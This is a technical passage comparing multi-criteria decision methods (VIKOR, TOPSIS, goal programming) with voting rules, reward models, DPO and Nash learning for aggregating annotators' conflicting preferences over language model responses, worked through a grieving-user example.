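When each column represents a person, S is the group's total loss and R is the largest loss to any one member. *Extended VIKOR method in comparison with outranking methods* (Opricovic and Tzeng, 2007) traces both measures to Yu's idea of group regret. S is the distance from the ideal with p = 1, and R is the distance with p = infinity. VIKOR ranks options by total loss when v is 1 and by the largest individual loss when v is 0.

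Intermediate values of v avoid the flaw that compromise programming has at p = infinity, because a change that helps one group and harms nobody lowers S without raising R. This is the same fix as adding a multiple of the total regret to the largest regret, but with a much larger multiple. In the example, v = 0.5 corresponds to a multiple of 0.5 instead of 0.01. B leads when v is below 0.692, and A leads above that.

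Opricovic and Tzeng describe v as a choice of decision procedure. Values above 0.5 stand for "voting by majority rule", values around 0.5 for consensus, and values below 0.5 for a decision "with veto". These labels are helpful but loose. S adds up the sizes of people's regrets, so a minority with large regrets can outweigh a majority with small ones. A low v doesn't give anyone a real veto either, because if A and C were the only responses available, some group would get its worst response at any v.

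Weights further weaken the supposed veto. VIKOR applies them before taking the largest regret, so a small group can lose its protection, as it can in compromise programming when the weight is inside the power. Someone who lowers v to protect minorities should therefore compute R from the unweighted regrets and use the weights only in S.

Even v = 0.5 isn't quite neutral between S and R, because the largest regret counts in both. One correction sets v to (n + 1)/(2n) for n groups, which is 0.667 for three. At that value B's lead nearly disappears, with a Q of 0.296 against A's 0.333.

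The groups may also have no reason to accept a compromise. *Compromise in Cooperative Game and the VIKOR Method* (Opricović, 2009) applies VIKOR to conflicts between people and defines a compromise as an agreement that the parties reach by mutual concessions. Opricović considers compromise suitable when the parties have equal power and will all give something up, but not when power is unequal or the concerns at stake are too important to compromise. Annotators' ratings don't satisfy this definition by themselves, since the annotators never bargain with each other, and the developer chooses the groups, their weights and v. VIKOR can find a response that people might have agreed on, but someone would still have to ask them whether they accept it.

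### When VIKOR returns a set

VIKOR returns both B and A because the scores don't settle the choice between them at the chosen v. Opricović suggests using compromise solutions as a basis for negotiation, in which the parties can revise the weights. A developer could go back to the three groups and ask them about only A and B, or let users choose between the two. Compromise programming and TOPSIS normally produce a single winner even when the margin is small, as it is here for TOPSIS, at 0.004.

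But the required lead of 1/(J − 1) is a convention and doesn't depend on how reliable the ratings are. Collecting ten times as many ratings wouldn't change it, but adding two copies of C would lower it to 0.25 and make B the sole winner. If a developer wants the set to reflect uncertainty about what people think, she would do better to resample the annotators and see how often the leader changes.

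The set also depends on v. It contains only B if v is 0.346 or less. It never contains A without B, because even at v = 1 A's lead over B is only 0.444.

The stability condition fails when the option with the best Q is best on neither S nor R. This can happen if it comes second on both and the options that beat it on one measure do very badly on the other. VIKOR then returns the runner-up on Q as well. This may seem odd in a method designed to find compromises, since the option with the best Q is a natural middle course. The condition makes more sense if the groups disagree about whether to minimize the total loss or the largest individual loss, because neither side would have chosen that option.

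The 2007 version of VIKOR also checks how far one weight can move before the top-ranked option changes. The other weights scale in proportion to keep the total at 1. In the example at v = 0.5, B stays first while group 3's weight is between about 0.27 and 0.53. Below that range A leads, and above it C does. So the developer can put B first without defending exactly equal weights, but she does need to defend giving group 3 more than about a quarter of the total.

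VIKOR has a practical limitation when the data consist of pairs of responses. If equally weighted groups disagree about two responses, each response leaves some group with a normalized regret of 1, so R is the same for both and step 4 divides zero by zero. An implementation can drop that term, but this removes the measure of individual loss that distinguishes VIKOR from a weighted sum. VIKOR needs at least three responses to identify a compromise.

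### How much of the disagreement comes from normalization?

Opricovic and Tzeng compared the two methods on a choice between three mountains for a beginner climber, who wants low risk and high altitude and cares equally about both:

| Destination | Risk (1 to 5) | Altitude (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 3,000 |
| Middle | 2 | 3,750 |
| High | 5 | 4,500 |

VIKOR ranked the middle destination first. TOPSIS ranked the low one first, with a closeness of 0.762 against 0.722 for the middle one, although the middle one was slightly nearer the ideal. Opricovic and Tzeng then changed only the scales, adding 5 to every risk rating and measuring altitude in kilometres above a foothill at 1,000 metres. TOPSIS now ranked the middle destination first, while VIKOR's result didn't change.

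Vector normalization causes this switch. Adding a constant to a column keeps the differences between its entries the same but changes its length, and TOPSIS divides by that length. The same thing can happen when people give the scores. If group 1 had scored every response one point higher, its regrets would stay the same, but B would beat A under TOPSIS by 0.527 to 0.511. A group's habit of rating generously shouldn't decide which response a grieving user gets, so vector normalization is a poor choice for human ratings.

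When Opricovic and Tzeng divided each column by its range instead, TOPSIS agreed with VIKOR about the climber. This doesn't always remove the disagreement. For the grieving user, min-max normalization widens A's lead in TOPSIS, with a closeness of 0.586 for A and 0.518 for B. The remaining difference comes from how the methods combine the scores.

Opricovic and Tzeng's 2007 comparison used a real planning problem with six possible hydropower systems on the Drina River in the former Yugoslavia. Four criteria were economic, such as profit and cost, and four were social and environmental, such as the number of homes to relocate. With equal weights, VIKOR ranked a three-reservoir system first, while TOPSIS with vector normalization put a four-reservoir system first. The four-reservoir system cost more but required relocating 12 homes instead of 69.

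The two systems had almost the same total regret, 0.280 for three reservoirs and 0.290 for four. But the four-reservoir system was close to the worst of the six on cost, so its largest weighted regret was 0.121, compared with 0.067 for the three-reservoir system. VIKOR penalized this heavy loss on one criterion. In TOPSIS, vector normalization had given the social criteria extra influence. The number of homes varied much more relative to its size than profit did, so its normalized range was about six times as large. Here too, dividing by the range instead made TOPSIS favor the three-reservoir system.

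When the researchers doubled the weights of the four social criteria, VIKOR returned a set of three systems. When they multiplied those weights by 3.2, the system of four reservoirs moved into first place in the set. The project's decision makers preferred three reservoirs, as VIKOR originally had. This is weak evidence for the method because they could build that system in two phases, an advantage that wasn't among the eight criteria.

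### The choice of distance

Yoon pointed out in 1987 that the choice of distance can change the ranking. This happens in TOPSIS when other distances replace the straight-line distance. With p = 1 and min-max normalization, the distances from the ideal and the anti-ideal add up to the same number for every option, so an option's closeness is its mean score. A wins with 0.667 to B's 0.519. With p = infinity, D⁺ depends only on the largest regret and D⁻ only on the largest gain over a group's worst score. B wins with 0.526, and A and C tie at 0.5. So VIKOR and TOPSIS disagree about the grieving user partly because VIKOR has a separate term for the largest regret, whereas standard TOPSIS includes it only as part of a straight-line distance.

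*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) examines the same sensitivity in AI, using datasets instead of people as the criteria. It compares models that turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The study combined five ranking methods (TOPSIS, VIKOR, a weighted sum and two versions of a method based on pairwise comparisons) with three ways of setting weights, for a total of 15 ranking schemes. Only a small set of models stayed near the top across tasks, schemes and selections of datasets. For grouping French texts by topic, two large models ranked high under nearly every scheme, while the ranks of several models in the middle varied more.

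The choice of method therefore matters less when one option does well on almost every criterion. Such an option is unlikely to exist among responses that people disagree about.

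## How does goal programming replace the ideal with targets?

Compromise programming, TOPSIS and VIKOR take their reference points from the scores of the available responses. In goal programming, someone chooses a target for each criterion, and the best option is the one that misses the targets by the least. A target can be well below the best available score, and it doesn't change when a developer adds or removes a response.

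### From salaries to goals

The method began as a piece of statistics. Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955), in *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, needed a formula for executives' pay at a division of General Electric. The formula had to meet conditions fixed in advance, which ruled out ordinary regression. They instead minimized the sum of the absolute gaps between the formula and the data. To make this a linear problem, which computers of the time could solve, they split each gap into two deviation variables, neither of which can be negative:

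score + d − e = target

Here d is the shortfall and e is the excess. If an annotator wants a 150-word reply and gets 100 words, d is 50 and e is 0. Minimizing the sum of d and e over the five annotators who disagreed about length gives the median, 100 words. That earlier example was therefore a case of goal programming.

Charnes and Cooper introduced the name "goal programming" in a 1961 textbook. They applied the method to production requirements that no plan could satisfy together, keeping some as strict limits and turning the others into goals to approach. A developer whose annotators make incompatible demands has a similar problem. In *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations (Part I)* (1975), Charnes and Cooper noted that each goal could belong to a different player in a game, which would bring in ideas of cooperation and compromise.

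The analyst must also decide which deviations are unwanted. An annotator who asks for 150 words may dislike both longer and shorter replies, so both d and e count. With ratings, only the shortfall should count, since nobody minds a response that scores above the target.

### The three forms

González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, set out three standard forms. For n groups with shortfalls d₁ to dₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, they are:

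- Weighted: minimize w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ.
- Minimax: minimize max(w₁d₁, w₂d₂, …, wₙdₙ).
- Lexicographic: minimize d₁ first, then d₂ among the options that tie on d₁, and so on. A priority level can also hold a weighted sum of several shortfalls.

When the criteria have different units, analysts often divide each shortfall by its target to get a percentage, which fails if a target is zero. The three groups all rate responses to the grieving user in points, so the table below uses raw shortfalls from a target of 7 for each group:

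| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Response B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Response C | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

With equal weights, B wins under both the weighted and the minimax forms. A won in compromise programming when the distance was a plain sum (p = 1), but here points above the target don't count, so A gains nothing from scoring 10 and 9 with the first two groups instead of 7. If the targets were the ideal scores of 10, 9 and 10, the weighted form would be the same as compromise programming with p = 1 on the raw scores, and A would win with a total shortfall of 9 against B's 11. With one target for everybody, B has the smallest total shortfall if the target is between 1 and 8.5, and A does if it is above 8.5. The target therefore determines how much the majority's high scores count.

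González-Pachón and Romero also describe an extended form that mixes the weighted and minimax forms with an adjustable weight, much as VIKOR mixes total and largest regret.

In the lexicographic form, the winner depends on which group has first priority. If group 1 does, A wins, because no other response reaches 7 with that group. A also wins if group 2 comes first, and C wins if group 3 does. B never wins, although it was the clear choice under the other two forms.

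Once a priority level leaves only one option, the levels below it have no effect. González-Pachón and Romero cite a review of more than twenty published applications in which all but one had at least one priority level that made no difference. More than a quarter of the goals were redundant. When the goals belong to people, a group whose goal is redundant has no influence. High targets make this more likely because few options can meet them and so tie.

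Lexicographic priority is also extremely sensitive to small differences. Suppose every target is 6, which B meets exactly, and group 1 has first priority. If group 1 had scored B 5.9 instead, A would win, and group 3's score would fall from 6 to 1 to avoid a shortfall of 0.1 for group 1. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, warn that arbitrarily small changes in a problem's numbers can dramatically alter a lexicographic result.

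### Satisficing

The usual justification for goal programming is "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's term for searching for an option that is good enough. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people do the calculations needed to maximize anything in complex situations. He proposed a simpler rule, under which an option is satisfactory if it reaches a minimum level on every component of its payoff. The components could be one person's separate values or, in a group decision, each member's payoff.

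In Simon's example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. It is then reasonable to take the first acceptable offer. With experience, the seller's aspirations rise if satisfactory offers are easy to find and fall if they are scarce.

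Simon's rule only separates satisfactory options from unsatisfactory ones, whereas goal programming also ranks the options that miss a target. With targets of 7, none of the three responses is satisfactory. A developer who followed Simon could lower the targets, and if she lowered them all by the same amount, B would be the first response to pass, at 6. The minimax form with equal weights always picks the response that would pass first, because a response's largest shortfall is the amount by which all the targets would have to drop for it to pass. She could also keep the targets and sample more responses from the language model, which is closer to the seller's situation than choosing from a fixed list.

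### When a worse response ties

With targets of 5, B meets every target, and so does a response that scores 5 with every group, although every group prefers B. Both have shortfalls of zero, so they tie under all three forms of goal programming. If the analyst had also penalized scores above the targets, the worse response would win.

This is harmless for Simon's seller, because she may never see the better offer. The same reasoning applies to a developer who samples responses until one passes, if sampling and rating are expensive, but not to a developer who already has both responses and their scores.

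Setting more ambitious targets doesn't reliably solve the problem. Ogryczak and Lahoda construct an example in which the targets are unattainable and goal programming still returns an option that isn't Pareto optimal. The same can happen here if the targets are 7, 5 and 7 and the developer adds the response that scores 6, 7 and 6. The new response and B both miss the first and third targets by one point and meet the second, so they tie for first place, even though the new response is better than B for group 2 and no worse for the others.

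González-Pachón and Romero think critics exaggerated the flaw, since small changes to the method remove it. One is to add a final priority level that maximizes the total excess over the targets. With targets of 5, B has a total excess of 3 and the response that scores 5 throughout has none, so B wins. Anyone who adds this level accepts that reaching the targets isn't all that matters.

### Achievement functions

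Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, built that concession into the method from the start. He imagined a boss who sets aspiration levels for several objectives and a staff who prepare plans. If the levels are attainable, the staff should look for something even better. Otherwise, they should come as close as possible. In both cases they should propose only Pareto optimal plans.

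Wierzbicki called a function with these properties an achievement function, and the list of targets a reference point. A common version, for scores where higher is better, is

achievement = min(w₁g₁, w₂g₂, …, wₙgₙ) + ε × (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ)

where g is a group's score minus its target and ε is a small positive number. The best option has the highest achievement. Unlike a shortfall, g doesn't stop at the target, so a surplus counts. With targets of 5, weights of 1 and ε = 0.01, the results are:

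| Scores from the three groups | Sum of shortfalls | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 (response A) | 4 | −3.95 |
| 6, 6, 6 (response B) | 0 | 1.03 |
| 2, 3, 10 (response C) | 5 | −3.00 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 6, 7, 6 | 0 | 1.04 |

Three responses tie on shortfalls, but the achievement function ranks them correctly. Its first term is 1 for B, so every target could rise by one point before B missed any. A negative first term means that a response misses at least one target. If the reference point is the ideal, the formula gives the same ranking as compromise programming at p = infinity with the usual small correction.

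Ogryczak and Lahoda showed that goal programming software can handle such functions if the analyst gives surpluses a negative weight, so that they reduce the total penalty. They describe the change as technically small but philosophically crucial, since goal programming had always assumed that weights were zero or positive. Taking the minimum is important because, in a plain sum, fully rewarding surpluses would make the targets irrelevant, and A would win with the highest total score.

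They also extended the method to two levels for each criterion. The aspiration level is what someone wants, and the reservation level is what they require. Dissatisfaction is 0 at the aspiration level and 1 at the reservation level:

dissatisfaction = (aspiration − score) / (aspiration − reservation)

Dissatisfaction rises more steeply below the reservation level and falls more gently above the aspiration level. The method minimizes the largest dissatisfaction, with a small extra term for the average. Suppose each group has an aspiration level of 7 and a reservation level of 4, and dissatisfaction rises twice as fast below 4. B's largest dissatisfaction is 0.33, compared with 2.33 for C and 3 for A. The response that scores 5 for every group gets 0.67, so it no longer ties with B. Ogryczak and Lahoda proved that the selected option falls below a reservation level only if no available option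 meets them all.

### Targets as minimum claims

Reservation levels can represent a claim to a decent minimum, which is hard to express as regret. Group 3's regret measures how far a response is from the group's favourite, which other people may have no duty to provide. A target of 4 could mean that no group should get an answer it finds insulting. Wierzbicki similarly suggested reading a reference point as a consumer's subsistence threshold, below which dissatisfaction depends on how far the consumer is from meeting basic needs.

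Philosophers who think justice requires everyone to have enough have faced a problem like that of the tied responses. According to *Why not More Equality?*, Liam Shields rejects the version of this view that ignores what happens above the threshold, because it cannot condemn huge inequalities between people who all have enough. He proposes instead that once people have enough, there is a shift in the weight of our reasons to benefit them further. The two-level method has a comparable shift at each of its levels, but the analyst picks the number that sets how steep it is.

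The weighted form is a bad way to protect a minimum that people have a right to. With a target of 9 for everyone, A has a smaller total shortfall than B, 8 against 9, even though group 3 gives A a score of 1. A lexicographic order can do better if its levels rank complaints by how serious they are, regardless of which group makes them. The first level could cover every group's shortfall below 4, and the second every group's shortfall below 7. A and C are then eliminated at the first level, and the response that scores 6, 7 and 6 wins at the second.

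When every available response breaks someone's minimum, goal programming still returns the least bad one. In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, by contrast, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) built a small model that rejects all the proposed actions if each violates a fixed floor. Refusal is a sensible default for dangerous computer commands, but a grieving user may be worse off with no answer than with a clumsy one.

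Whoever sets the targets also has a great deal of power over the result. Wierzbicki proved that the boss can get practically any Pareto-optimal plan by moving the aspiration levels, whatever the staff prefer. This is convenient for one person exploring her options, but when the criteria represent different groups of people, a developer who wants response A can set the targets at 10, 9 and 1 and then report that A meets every group's target.

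Equal targets would block this manoeuvre, but they assume that a 7 from one group means the same as a 7 from another, a comparison of levels that regret-based methods avoid. Letting each group state its own target removes that assumption but gives groups a reason to overstate what they need. Simon's account suggests that some groups might also ask for too little. If aspirations fall when satisfactory options are scarce, groups that language models have long served badly may have learned to expect bad answers, and setting low targets for them would then prolong their disadvantage.

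A partial remedy is to let people revise their targets after they see what is possible. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988), in *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support Part I*, argue that decision makers learn while they use such a system and shouldn't be expected to arrive with fixed preferences. If several groups were involved, they would also be bargaining each time they revised the targets, so the developer would need rules about who may change which target.

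Since a group's score is an average, B could also meet a target of 5 for group 3 even if half the group gave it a 2. If the minimum is a right, it belongs to individuals, and each person should have their own column. But among thousands of annotators, a few will probably give every response a very low score, so no response would meet everyone's minimum. It would be more practical to set a target for the share of each group's members who score a response at or above the minimum.

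## How do voting rules and reward models settle the same disagreement?

Voting rules work from rankings, so they need no targets, ideal point or common unit for different people's scores. They also don't account for how strongly people hold their preferences. The usual way of fitting a reward model amounts to a voting rule, even though the model gives every response a number. For the grieving user, the standard voting rules and the standard reward model all pick response A. VIKOR ranks response B first, as does compromise programming with p = 2 or higher.

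### Counting rankings

Groups 1 and 2 rank the responses A, B, C, and group 3 ranks them C, B, A. The Borda count gives a response one point for each response that a group ranks below it, so A gets 4 points, B gets 3 and C gets 2. The Copeland rule holds a majority vote on each pair and counts how many votes each response wins. A beats B and C by two groups to one, and B beats C by the same margin, so A has two wins, B has one and C has none. A is the Condorcet winner because it beats every other response in a pairwise vote.

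Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring a response that no group strongly objects to over one with a narrower majority behind it, and sometimes it does. If three people rank A, B, C and two people rank B, C, A, then B gets 7 Borda points and A gets 6, although A beats B by three votes to two. But Borda doesn't favour the middle response when two camps have exactly opposite rankings. That response averages 1 point per person, and the larger camp's favourite always averages more. B could therefore never win outright for the grieving user, whatever the size of group 3.

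Borda is compromise programming with p = 1, applied to ranks instead of scores. If every group gives its favourite a 2, its second choice a 1 and its last choice a 0, the normalized regrets are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the response with the most Borda points has the smallest total regret. With p = 2, B's distance from the ideal is 0.866 and A's is 1, so B wins. A developer who has only rankings can still use a distance method if she assumes that each step down any group's ranking is an equally large loss.

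That assumption can hide score differences that change which response wins under compromise programming. If groups 1 and 2 had both given response A a 7, instead of a 10 and a 9, their rankings would stay the same and A would still win every vote. But A's total score would fall to 15, below B's 18, and B would win compromise programming even with p = 1, with a total normalized regret of 0.894 against A's 1.

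### The vote inside a reward model

Bradley-Terry reward learning reproduces the Borda ranking under two idealized conditions: the model can give each response any reward, whatever it gives the others, and the developer knows what share of people prefer each response to each other one. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Write P(y, z) for the share of people who prefer response y to response z, r(y) for the reward of y, and σ for the logistic function. The developer chooses the rewards that minimize

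loss = −average over pairs of [P(y, z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))]

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

The right side is y's chance of beating a randomly drawn response, which is its Borda score on a different scale. The left side is the fitted model's prediction of that chance. It depends on y only through r(y) and rises with it, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward. The equation goes back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

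So the fitted model gets each response's average win rate right but can be wrong about particular pairs. Suppose the members of each group always choose the response their group scored higher. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. The best-fitting rewards are 0.47 for A, 0 for B and −0.47 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts that A beats B 61% of the time and C 72% of the time, which average to the true figure of 67%.

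Training can turn small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour. In the idealized case, it multiplies each response's original probability by exp(strength × reward). The strength is higher when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. If the model initially gave the three responses equally often, a strength of 1 would raise A's share to about half, and a strength of 10 would raise it to 99%. At that strength, Group 3, a third of the population, would almost never see its favourite.

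Real reward models can't set each response's reward independently, so they can reverse a unanimous preference. The Borda score also depends on which responses the developer samples for comparison, so near-copies of one response can change the ranking.

Many developers take a majority vote among the annotators on each pair and train only on the winning label. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule. For the five people in the earlier example, a reward model fitted to individual choices ranks B first, while one fitted to majority labels ranks A first. The vote therefore changes which people get their way, even though the developer may think of it as a way to remove noise.

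Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that DPO is equivalent to RLHF in their idealized setting, so it follows Borda there too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests a different rule, closer to Copeland's, because it describes DPO as selecting a policy that does well in a tournament between outputs.

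### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose four people rank three responses A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Each response wins one comparison and loses one, so there is no Condorcet winner and all three tie under the Copeland rule.

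A maximal lottery handles such a cycle by choosing a response at random, with probabilities that depend on the majority margins. To compare two lotteries, one can draw a response from each and ask a random person which they prefer. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it on average. The same probabilities are an optimal strategy in a game where two players each name a response and the payoff is the majority margin between the two responses. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margin is 3 between A and B, 5 between B and C, and 1 between A and C, so the probabilities are 5/9 for A, 1/9 for B and 3/9 for C.

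A maximal lottery randomizes, and so gives each group a turn, only when majority preferences form a cycle. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so the grieving user would receive A every time.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the idea to language models. The developer trains a model to predict how often people prefer one response to another, without giving each response a single score. She then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, usually by training the language model against versions of itself. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery.

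### How much satisfaction can pairwise choices lose?

Gölz and colleagues compare these methods by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. They assume each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses between two responses according to a Bradley-Terry model based on their own utilities. The model's inverse temperature, β, sets how reliably people choose the response they like better. With β = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time, but someone whose utilities differ by only 0.1 picks the one they like better 62% of the time.

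For NLHF and maximal lotteries, even with unlimited data,

distortion = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.5 when β = 5, and close to β/2 whenever β is large. When there are many responses and each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a better worst case. Borda's worst case is at most the square of the formula above, but when β is large it is at least about β, which is twice as bad.

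The loss comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep for small differences in utility and flattens for large ones. Suppose β = 5 and there are many possible responses, one of which is special. A fifth of the population values it at 1 and everything else at 0. The other four fifths value it at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The first group almost always chooses the special response. The second group leans against it only slightly, but is large enough that the special response wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. All other pairs also split evenly, so the comparison data don't single out the special response, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

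The guarantee for NLHF relies on the same curve. Let L be its slope at zero, which is 1/4, and ℓ its average slope between a utility difference of 0 and one of 1. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy's win rate against a rival can exceed one half by at most

β × (L × policy's average utility − ℓ × rival's average utility)

An NLHF policy wins at least half the time on average against any rival, including the policy with the highest average utility. The expression therefore can't be negative, so the NLHF policy achieves at least ℓ/L of the best possible average utility. The argument for Borda loses the factor ℓ/L twice, because Borda compares both the winner and the best response with a random third response instead of with each other.

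*The Sign Estimator* likewise reports that the standard way of fitting reward models can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Careful annotators don't solve this. As β rises, people's choices follow their utilities more closely but carry less information about strength, since a slight preference produces the same answer as a strong one, and so the guarantee gets worse.

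When the policy has to stay close to its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, while the bound for NLHF stays the same. The proof uses an example in which the frequencies of the compared responses differ greatly from those in the starting model's output. Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF does when the frequencies match. The result is a good reason to collect comparisons on the model's own outputs, but we can infer little from it about the typical loss. In the grieving user's case there is no loss by this measure, because A has the highest average score.

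### What one comparison per person hides

Distortion concerns only average utility, which compromise programming optimizes when p = 1. Calculating distances that penalize large individual losses requires information about how losses are distributed across people. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) notes that preference datasets typically don't keep annotators' identities, which leaves about one bit of information per person.

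Populations that need different compromises can all split evenly on every pair of responses. Suppose half the people in one population rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, so the natural compromise is B. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, so the natural compromise is A. In a third, nobody cares which response they get and people choose at random, so no compromise is needed. No method can find the compromise from the pairwise splits alone, because they are the same in all three populations.

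Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove the point more generally. They assume that a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, such as relevance or style. If half the annotators have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, then one half chooses each response as often as the other half rejects it. Overall, annotators choose each response in a pair 50% of the time, whatever the weights are, so collecting more such comparisons doesn't help identify the weights.

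Part of the ambiguity comes from forcing people to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether recorded disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, indifference hidden by forced choices, or both. Annotators could report ties instead, and Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extended the Bradley-Terry model to learn from them. Ties would reveal the indifferent population, but they wouldn't distinguish the first two populations, where everyone has a definite preference.

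Knowing each annotator's group helps more. If the developer computes separate win rates for the two halves of the first population, she will see that both rank B second. But the same problem returns within each group, and the groups she has recorded, such as age or country, may not be the ones that disagree on the question. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about annotators can substantially improve a policy meant to maximize average reward.

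### Richer questions

Asking each person to choose one of the three responses is enough to tell the example populations apart. In the first, half the people choose A, half choose C, and nobody chooses B. In the second, nobody chooses A. In the indifferent population, each response gets about a third of the choices. Asking each person to compare B with A and then B with C also works, because each person in the first population picks B exactly once, while each person in the second picks it both times or never.

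Three groups of researchers have generalized this kind of observation into theorems, under different assumptions. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a result from econometrics to show that having each annotator choose once among three responses is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. Their proof assumes unlimited annotators, rewards that are weighted sums of known features, logistic choices and enough variety in the responses.

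*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution across the population, so people who like one response may tend to like or dislike another. Pairwise choices cannot reveal these correlations, but best-of-three choices reveal both the correlations and the average utilities, except for an overall scale and a shift that affects all of a person's utilities equally. The shift doesn't matter for distance methods because it cancels out of regrets.

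The amount of data could be a problem, though. The number of observations that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove sufficient grows with the square of the number of responses and with the 24th power of 1/γ, where γ is a lower limit on how common each possible ranking of any three responses is. Halving γ multiplies that number of observations by more than 16 million. Much less data may be enough in practice, but rare rankings are the hardest to learn about, and a method that protects small minorities depends on them.

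Ge and colleagues also use weighted sums of features, and assume that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any direction in the space of features. Each person's taste is a direction in that space, and people choose the response that lies further in their own direction. The average of the directions they choose therefore points towards their average taste. With one comparison per person, the developer can learn this average and find the response with the highest average utility. With a second comparison, she can also learn how people's answers to different questions are related, which Ge and colleagues prove is enough to determine the entire distribution of tastes. A single question about whether someone *strongly* prefers one response is also enough, for almost any definition of "strongly".

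Once the developer knows the spread of utilities, she can penalize inequality. Ge and colleagues suggest maximizing the average utility minus α times the standard deviation. With the grieving user's scores, A has an average of 6.67 and a standard deviation of 4.03, while B has an average of 6 and no spread. Even a mild penalty is enough for B to win, since α only has to be above about 0.17.

Ge and colleagues' first result seems to contradict Gölz and colleagues, who proved that one comparison per person can't always identify the response with the highest average utility. The results differ because Ge and colleagues give everyone's taste the same length. This rules out the population used in Gölz and colleagues' proof, in which a few people care intensely and the rest hardly care. Equal length is an assumed unit for comparing people, much like min-max normalization. Asking richer questions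 can show who disagrees with whom and about what, but it can't show that one person's strong preference matters as much as another's.

### Response times and ratings

The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is, as Halpern and colleagues mention. Developers could record response times without asking annotators for anything more. But a slow answer is ambiguous, since the annotator may have been torn between two good responses or may just have had more text to read.

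Direct ratings avoid the identification problem because a person who rates every response fills in a whole column of the decision matrix. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses such ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which thousands of people rated the same four coffees. Compromise programming or VIKOR could run on such data without further modelling, though people's scores would still need a common unit.

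With thousands of people as columns, the largest individual regret is almost useless, since every option will probably be somebody's least favourite. One could first reduce the population to a few representative rankings. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* that these rankings can always be chosen to preserve positions proportionally. For example, if at least two fifths of the people put a response in their top three, at least two of five representative rankings will too. A response that everyone ranks first or second will therefore be first or second in every representative ranking, so a widely acceptable compromise stays visible. It is sometimes impossible to preserve the vote shares for every pair of responses in the same way. The method also needs full rankings, which most preference datasets don't contain.

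Even with better data, preferences may be the wrong input. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that combining people's stated preferences may not reflect their welfare or what is morally acceptable. They would rather have the people affected agree on standards for each AI system's role. Their objection applies to both voting and distance-based methods. If a group prefers a response that flatters it, for instance, both will count that preference.

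### Protecting the worst-served group

Two methods for training language models come close to compromise programming with p = infinity. In one, Chidambaram and colleagues sort annotators into types by their choices and train a separate policy for each type. A type's regret is the reward it would get from its own policy minus the reward it gets from a shared one. They look for the shared policy that makes the largest regret as small as possible, and approximate it by repeatedly giving more weight to the types with the most regret.

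They contrast this with MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, which trains several reward models and maximizes the lowest reward that any group receives. Both rules choose B for the grieving user, but they can choose differently if some group dislikes every option. Suppose a fourth group scores A and B at 1 and C at 2. Maximizing the lowest score now selects C, although groups 1 and 2 score it at only 2 and 3. Minimizing the largest regret in raw points still selects B, because the fourth group loses only one point by not getting C.

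The better answer depends on whether the fourth group is badly off or just rates strictly. If it just rates strictly, maximizing the lowest score gives that group control over the result for no good reason. Using regret avoids this error, but when the points come from models fitted to comparisons, the shared policy can favour whichever group chooses most consistently.

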